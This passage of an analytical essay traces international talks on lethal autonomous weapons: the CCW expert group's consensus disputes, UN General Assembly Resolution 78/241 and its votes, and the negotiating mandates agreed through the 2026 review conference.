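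These judgements differ mainly in what they compare the report with. The report contains very little compared with a treaty, or even with the draft. Compared with the 2022 conclusions, however, it adds weak versions of a prohibition, limits on operation and a reference to control. It is also slightly stronger than the draft on ethics, since it states that ethical considerations should guide the group's future work. That is progress, though none of it is binding and it took all ten of the group's allotted days.

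Article 36 drew a more suspicious conclusion from the same concessions. It had expected a poor outcome and was more interested that Russia, China, India and the United States had allowed any substance at all. It reasoned that a complete failure would have made negotiations outside the CCW more likely, so these governments conceded just enough "to keep other states on the hook". The theory is hard to test, because a blocked report and a thin one would both count against the same governments. A simpler explanation is that they accepted the sentences that did not harm their interests. But the report did help defenders of the forum. On 1 November, according to the United Nations record, a delegation opposing a resolution on autonomous weapons argued in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that the expert group was already "adopting substantive reports, including this year".

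## The dispute over consensus and the move to the General Assembly

### The case against consensus

By late 2022, the dispute over autonomous weapons had become partly about which forum should host the talks. In its November 2022 report, Human Rights Watch urged governments to stop trying to make rules inside the CCW, largely because of the consensus rule.

Human Rights Watch argued that the consensus rule favours the major military powers, even though every party has the same veto in theory, because they have stronger political and strategic reasons to block alone. This seems right, since a small state that held up a conference would probably harm its other diplomatic relations, while Russia had little goodwill left to lose in 2022.

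The consensus rule also makes it easy to delay the talks, as happened in 2022 with arguments over procedure. Human Rights Watch added that the parties had set no deadline for finishing their work, so blocking had no consequences. When a session failed, the group could continue for another year on much the same mandate. The agreed text contained only what nobody had opposed, so it did not show that most governments wanted a treaty.

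Consensus can't be the whole explanation, though, because the parties also adopted their protocols on blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war by consensus. The lack of a common purpose, another of Human Rights Watch's complaints, explains more. Most governments wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons, several military powers wanted voluntary ones, and Russia wanted none. In July 2022 some delegations praised the weapons at such length that Panama pointed out that the forum was not meant for promoting arms. Majority voting might well have produced a treaty, but with aims that far apart, the opponents would probably have refused to join it.

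Human Rights Watch also considered observers' access insecure. Within about six months of its report, two chairs, including Damico, had sent observers out of the room.

The proposed remedy was a separate process for states that already wanted new law, with majority votes, a firm deadline and access for civil society. Governments had negotiated the treaties banning anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) this way, outside the UN. The General Assembly had initiated the treaty banning nuclear weapons (2017). In all three cases, governments had first lost patience with a forum that worked by consensus.

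### The case for keeping the military powers

Defenders of the CCW reply that its parties include the states that build autonomous weapons, and that rules made without those states may not bind them. Several delegations argued along these lines on 1 November 2023 in the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee (UN General Assembly, 2023). Russia said that all the key states in research and practical use took part in the GGE. Israel said that the CCW's results had the greatest practical effect because the forum balanced military and humanitarian considerations. Poland added that other forums often lacked the technical and diplomatic capacity.

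These three governments had an interest in a forum that could not act without their consent. Russia opposed any treaty, Israel considered existing law sufficient, and Poland had co-written a set of draft articles with the United States that would not have created new law. But the argument is more than an excuse for delay, because Argentina and Pakistan also defended the CCW at the same meeting, and both wanted a binding protocol.

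Acheson answers that governments made most disarmament law without the states that had the weapons. Delegates at the same meeting also voted on resolutions about the mine and cluster munition treaties, and those from states outside the treaties explained why they had not joined. Their explanations give some evidence on whether such law works. South Korea, which belongs to neither treaty, has suspended exports of anti-personnel mines since 1997, and since 2008 its defence ministry has planned to acquire only cluster munitions that deactivate themselves and fail less than 1 per cent of the time. Singapore, also outside both treaties, suspended exports of cluster munitions in November 2008. These dates are close enough to those of the two treaties to suggest that the treaties had some influence on non-members.

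The influence has limits. Russia complained at the meeting that the United States was supplying cluster munitions to Ukraine, though Russia has itself used them extensively there. None of the three countries had joined the treaty banning them. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the military powers would probably have a similar effect, restraining middle-sized states somewhat and the states most likely to fight with the weapons much less. It might do a little worse, since anyone can recognise a landmine, but a drone's autonomy depends on software that outsiders can't inspect.

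Brazil's own position was closer to the defenders' than its criticism of the consensus rule in 2021 might suggest. It abstained on the cluster munition resolution, explaining that it had stayed out of the treaty negotiations because a parallel process did not help to strengthen the CCW. It also thought the treaty had loopholes that favoured countries with advanced arms industries. Brazil had said in 2021 that it would consider a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the CCW, but it evidently saw this as a last resort.

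### The Austrian draft

Governments could also take the subject to the General Assembly without leaving the CCW. The Assembly decides by vote, and about a third of its 193 members do not belong to the CCW. Its resolutions do not bind states, but it can start negotiations or ask the Secretary-General to act.

In October 2022, 70 states delivered a joint statement on autonomous weapons in the First Committee. In February 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea held a summit in The Hague on the responsible military use of artificial intelligence, a wider subject. Costa Rica hosted a regional conference the following week, where Latin American and Caribbean governments called for a binding treaty. Luxembourg held a conference in April, and Trinidad and Tobago held another regional one in September. These meetings gave governments practice in discussing the weapons in settings where Russia had no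 veto, and involved countries that had rarely taken part in Geneva.

On 11 October 2023, almost five months after the GGE had adopted its thin second report under Damico, Austria submitted a draft resolution to the First Committee. The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), is usually called Resolution 78/241. In the first of its four operative paragraphs, the Assembly stressed the urgent need to address concerns about these weapons, "in particular" through the GGE. In the second, it asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, including on the role of humans in the use of force, and to submit a report with those views attached. In the third, it asked him to invite views from the ICRC, civil society, scientists, industry and international organisations as well. In the fourth, it put the subject on its agenda for the following year.

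The Assembly did not open negotiations, create a new body, or take a position on the two-tier approach or a treaty. It also welcomed the "significant progress" of the GGE. Some of this deference was meant to win votes. Türkiye said it appreciated amendments that emphasised the CCW's role, though it still abstained. But the resolution secured a UN document in which every government could state its position without another government deleting it, which campaigners had repeatedly failed to get in Geneva.

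### The votes

| | First Committee, 1 November 2023 | General Assembly, 22 December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 164, including Brazil | 152, including Brazil |
| Against | 5: Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia | 4: Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| Abstaining | 8: China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates | 11: the same eight, with Madagascar, Niger and South Sudan |

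Support fell by 12 votes between the November and December rounds, mainly because fewer members voted. In the UN General Assembly's December roll call, 26 members did not vote, ten more than in November. Only Madagascar and South Sudan moved from voting in favour to abstaining.

The committee also voted separately on 11 paragraphs, and these votes show more precisely what each opponent disliked. No state voted against the request for a report, though Russia abstained. Russia, Belarus and Mali voted against returning to the subject the next year and against inviting the views of civil society, the ICRC and the other outside bodies. Russia, whose objections had twice helped to remove observers from the room in Geneva, lost the New York vote on inviting their views by 152 to 3.

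India cast the only vote against the paragraph affirming that international law applies to autonomous weapons. It explained its vote by saying that the text should have kept to "lethal" autonomous weapons and that it included ideas on which there was no agreement, such as regional stability. China and Israel also objected to the omission of "lethal", and Israel warned that it would make the debate broader and slower. The word affects the scope of any future rules, since a weapon that destroys only equipment may be autonomous without being lethal.

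### How governments explained themselves

Russia, Iran and the United States explained their positions on the draft before the vote. Russia said that the GGE had been operating successfully and adopting substantive reports, and that the resolution would undermine it. Russia itself had done more than any other government to remove the substance from those reports. It also described the GGE as "the only and best forum" and wrongly claimed that the 11 guiding principles of 2019 had reaffirmed this. The principles describe the CCW only as "an" appropriate forum.

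Russia objected to substance as well as procedure. It argued that autonomous weapons could carry out some tasks more efficiently than human operators and with fewer errors, and that the resolution presented only the dangers. It rejected any binding instrument or moratorium, and denied that humanity, public conscience or human rights could be the sole grounds for restricting a weapon.

Iran abstained for different reasons. It wanted a clear definition of the weapons, and it objected to a mention of a conference that had excluded some member states.

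The United States was "pleased to support" the resolution. It hoped that the Secretary-General's report would help the GGE, and it welcomed the invitation to civil society. But it opposed any parallel process and thought the time was not right to negotiate a treaty. It considered the draft articles it had submitted with six allies the best way forward, because they would clarify how existing law applies to autonomous weapons. The United States regarded this clarification as necessary before anyone could responsibly negotiate a treaty. Australia, one of the six allies, took nearly the same position after the vote. These governments gave up little by voting in favour, because the resolution committed nobody to anything beyond a report.

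Several other governments that voted in favour added reservations after the vote. South Africa had abstained on the request for a report because, it said, CCW parties had already stated their views and the report would cost money. South Korea warned against setting "an arbitrary deadline", whereas Human Rights Watch had criticised the lack of a deadline. Japan welcomed the substantive progress in the GGE's 2023 report and called it meaningful that everyone had agreed not to use weapons incapable of complying with IHL. Critics had dismissed the wording of that agreement as circular.

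Egypt called the GGE's progress "quite minimal" and blamed states that believed they could keep absolute dominance in these technologies. Indonesia called the resolution a crucial step and valued the chance to involve countries outside the CCW.

Taken together, the explanations of vote showed more concern for protecting the CCW than the vote itself did, partly because of the committee's procedure. The committee's chair reminded Germany during the same meeting that a main sponsor should not explain its position on its own draft, so Austria could not use this part of the debate to make its case. Governments that were content with the text also had little reason to speak.

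Brazil said it had voted in favour because the GGE might benefit from "fresher views coming from a wider audience". It said it had been privileged to preside over the group during Damico's two years as chair, and that the group had made good progress thanks to the many delegations that had submitted proposals. Brazil called it "no small achievement" that the group had agreed by consensus, in a difficult international climate, on a framework that combined prohibitions and regulations.

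That description of the 2023 report is accurate but generous, given how little the agreed prohibition covers. Brazil also said observer states, the ICRC and non-governmental organisations played an active part in the GGE's deliberations. It did not mention that its own ambassador had excluded them from the final hours of the talks in May. Brazil wanted the Assembly to wait for the CCW's November meeting before anyone defined the group's next task.

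Israel praised "the skilful leadership of Ambassador Damico" and the progress of the past year in particular. Unlike the joint statement of May 2023, this praise came after governments had seen the result. But Israel had resisted much of Damico's draft and was arguing against a rival forum, so it had reasons to present his second year as a success. Its praise is better evidence that the sceptics found the final report acceptable than that he had defended his draft well.

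### The mandate of November 2023

The CCW parties met in Geneva two weeks after the committee's vote, again in informal mode. They instructed the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" and to report to the review conference in 2026. They left open what kind of instrument it would be, and the group still had to agree by consensus.

This was somewhat more than Damico had managed to get into the GGE's May report. Treaty supporters could treat the word "instrument" as a document to work towards, and the 2026 conference as a deadline of sorts. Opponents could still say they had promised no treaty, because a set of guidelines is also an instrument.

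The vote in New York may have helped the CCW agree on a new mandate. The United States, Australia and Japan had said on 1 November that they wanted the CCW to agree on a strong one, and 164 governments had just shown that they could act on the subject without unanimity. If the Geneva talks had again produced little of substance, the case for moving them out of the CCW would have been stronger. However, the only evidence that the vote helped is its timing, and governments had been discussing a new mandate since the spring.

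### From 2024 to the review conference of 2026

In December 2024, the General Assembly adopted a second resolution on the subject by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. It arranged informal consultations in New York for 2025, which were again discussions rather than negotiations.

In Geneva, the GGE finished its work in early September 2026 by agreeing on the set of elements. Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026) reports that American and Russian representatives had pushed to delete or weaken widely supported provisions. Human Rights Watch judged the GGE more hopefully than it had in 2022. Its *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the final report did not fully reflect the group's progress but gave governments a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. It urged them to start at the November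 review conference, in the forum that Human Rights Watch had advised them to abandon in 2022.

In October 2026 Brazil joined Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in formally proposing negotiations on a new CCW protocol. As Løvold describes the proposal, an expert group open to all states would meet for 25 days in 2027, in three sessions, and present a draft protocol to that year's annual meeting. The talks Damico chaired had been given only ten days a year and no instruction to negotiate. The seven states did not specify any prohibitions, but proposed that negotiators build on the elements agreed in September. Stop Killer Robots and the ICRC welcomed the proposal.

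The review conference opened on 16 November with a familiar dispute over the agenda. Russia objected to it on the first day, blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union, so the delegations talked informally. Stanciuc (2026) relays these details from Politico and NPR in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany supported an "international instrument" but not specifically a binding protocol.

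Negotiators announced an agreement at half past four on Saturday morning. The parties will "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons under IHL, and the experts will report in 2028. This is a little stronger than the 2023 mandate to formulate elements of an instrument, since "elaborate" sounds more like drafting. But the decision doesn't mention a legally binding instrument, and the parties could spend another two years disagreeing about what they are drafting.

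News outlets gave different but accurate accounts of the same decision. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) presented it as a watered-down agreement, while Stanciuc reported that the talks had ended without a treaty mandate. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument.

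Brazil, Austria, Belgium and Ireland had softened their positions in the final hours. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that they were afraid of leaving with nothing. Damico may have reasoned similarly on the last nights of his 2022 and 2023 sessions, when he too accepted a weak text that everyone could agree to.

At the start of the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). 130 votes would be a comfortable majority in the General Assembly, which could start treaty negotiations as it did for nuclear weapons. So far these governments have not used their majority this way. Many of them want the military powers to join the treaty, and the seven states that proposed negotiations in October 2026 again chose the CCW as the forum.
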